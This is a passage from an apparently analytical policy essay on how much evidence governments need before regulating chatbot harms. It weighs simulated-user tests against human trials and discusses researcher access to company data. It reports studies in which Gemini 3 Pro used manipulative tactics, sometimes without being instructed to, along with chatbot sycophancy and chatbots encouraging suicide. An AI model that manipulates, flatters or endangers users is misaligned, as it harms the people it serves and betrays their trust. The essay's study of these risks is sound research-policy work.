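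That group had only about 40 people, so the interval runs from roughly 17% to 48%. It excludes 57%, but the two tests differed. The human participants knew that nobody would really take their money, which may have made them more willing to pay. They had also just watched a video about the history of AI, and their trust in AI fell afterward, which may have made them less willing. The result is a good reason to distrust the simulated figure, but it is too imprecise to provide a corrected one.

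DeepMind's simulations differed from its human experiments too. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of its messages to simulated users, about twice the share in its conversations with people. Simulated users can therefore change how the tested model behaves as well as how often it appears to succeed.

Other researchers have found that models simulate people's opinions poorly. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to reproduce participants' starting opinions. Only some models simulated changes of opinion that resembled the real ones, and only when the researchers supplied the starting opinions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes a known paradox in which people disclose more about themselves when they have explicit control over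 their data. Some simulations produced the opposite result. The paper concludes that researchers can use simulated users to find problems worth investigating, but not to reliably estimate the size of an effect.

### What each design can justify

A design should be strong enough for the decision that depends on it. The table starts with the cheapest evidence.

| Design | What it can establish | Policy step it can justify |
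|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | That a model will attempt something harmful | Fix the model's behaviour, and choose what to test on people |
| One-session survey experiment | An immediate change, compared with whatever the other group did | Pay for a replication, or add a cheap safeguard that is easy to withdraw |
| Independent, preregistered replications with an active comparison | That a particular feature causes the change, and roughly how much | Set a design standard for that feature, or require companies to test for it |
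| Deactivation and field trials that record behaviour | What happens when people use or stop using a product in ordinary life | Restrict a product, or spend public money on it |
| Company product tests open to outsiders | Small effects on real users and, with health records, some rare harms | Keep, tighten or repeal a specific rule, and support enforcement |

These grades assume that each study is done well. A deactivation experiment in which a quarter of one group drops out can be less reliable than a survey in which nobody does. The first row also has to stay separate from the others, because what a model attempts is a different question from what it achieves.

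By this standard, the DeepMind study belongs in the second row. It is large and has a useful comparison, but the company tested its own model in single sessions. It can justify further tests and some safeguards, but not a claim that Gemini is safe or that it manipulates the public. Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments are in the same row and justify asking companies to test a less flattering version. Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment comes close to the fourth row, but its main outcomes were self-reported and nobody has replicated it. It therefore justifies running a larger trial, but not yet restricting ChatGPT.

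A government could easily go too far in acting on the study by Fan and colleagues. Besides testing MakeMePay, they had some participants play the part of a language model in training, in a tutorial of about 15 minutes. This lowered the odds that an AI would then persuade them by 42%, with an interval from 4% to 65%. It would be sensible to repeat the experiment with more people before putting the tutorial in every school, especially since the tutorial also seemed to make people less willing to give to a charity.

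Regulators shouldn't wait for a trial before acting on severe harms, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. A transcript is enough to establish that failure, and incident reports can reveal others.

### How long should governments wait?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should demand. In *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* (2020), Hans IJzerman and colleagues worried that psychologists were basing pandemic advice on studies that might not replicate. They proposed nine "evidence readiness levels", modelled on NASA's scale for judging whether a technology is ready for a mission. The levels begin with defining the problem and end with use in a real crisis, after tests in many settings. Most chatbot experiments would be somewhere in the middle.

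In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues apply a similar principle to AI but also want policy to produce evidence. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require more transparency, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) reply to this kind of argument by warning that a high standard of proof favours delay. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence, so requiring evidence before anyone acts rewards them for not collecting it. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that reveal risks, such as requirements to register models, document risk assessments and report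 incidents.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want governments to make companies produce evidence. They differ over what should happen in the meantime, and the answer depends on costs and on how long the evidence will take. Suppose a restriction would bring benefits worth $400 million a year if a harm is real and nothing if it isn't, and would cost $300 million a year either way. A trial could settle the question in a year. (These figures are invented.)

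| Chance that the harm is real | Average yearly gain from acting now | Average yearly gain from acting only if the trial confirms the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$100 million | $50 million |
| 90% | $60 million | $90 million |

At even odds, waiting is clearly better. At 90%, waiting forgoes $60 million in the first year and gains $30 million in each later year, so it makes up the loss after two more years. But if the trial takes ten years, or never happens, IJzerman's caution becomes the indefinite delay that Casper fears. A government can avoid this by giving a rule an expiry date, or by announcing that it will act on a set date unless a trial has shown that the harm is too small to matter. Companies would then have a reason to run the trial.

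Rules that produce evidence need much less evidence to justify them. For example, requiring a company to keep records of how it introduces new models, and to let qualified researchers analyse those records, has a modest cost and provides useful information whatever the researchers find.

### Who holds the data?

Companies own the products and the chat logs, and they can assign millions of users at random. They also pay for some of the research. OpenAI staff worked on the four-week trial of ChatGPT, Prolific funded the study that found few AI respondents on its platform, and Google DeepMind's staff designed the test that Google's models have to pass. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the DeepMind paper includes findings that a company might have preferred to leave out, such as manipulative tactics in 8.8% of messages from an AI that had no instructions to use them.

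The greater problem is evidence that outsiders can't check or never see. DeepMind has released the materials for its experiment and says it aims to release the data, so another team could repeat the experiment. Academics from outside the company chair the committee that approved it. But the outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro for related risks sent it about 75,000 prompts and classified the replies, without measuring its effect on people. A company can also run a product test, dislike the result and publish nothing, which would recreate the publication bias of academic nudge research.

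Social media research offers a partial model. Before the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics help design experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. The academics had the final say over the main papers' content, took no money from Meta and preregistered their analyses. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff handled the raw data and the academics depended on them to learn what data existed.

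A regulator could let outside researchers run experiments on chatbots without the company's permission. The researchers would choose the outcomes and preregister the analysis, and the company would assign users at random. A third party would hold the chats and link them to surveys or health records with users' consent. The company could check the report for private information and security risks but could not block its publication. Public money or a levy on all large AI companies could pay for the work, so that no researcher's next grant depended on the company whose product they had just tested.
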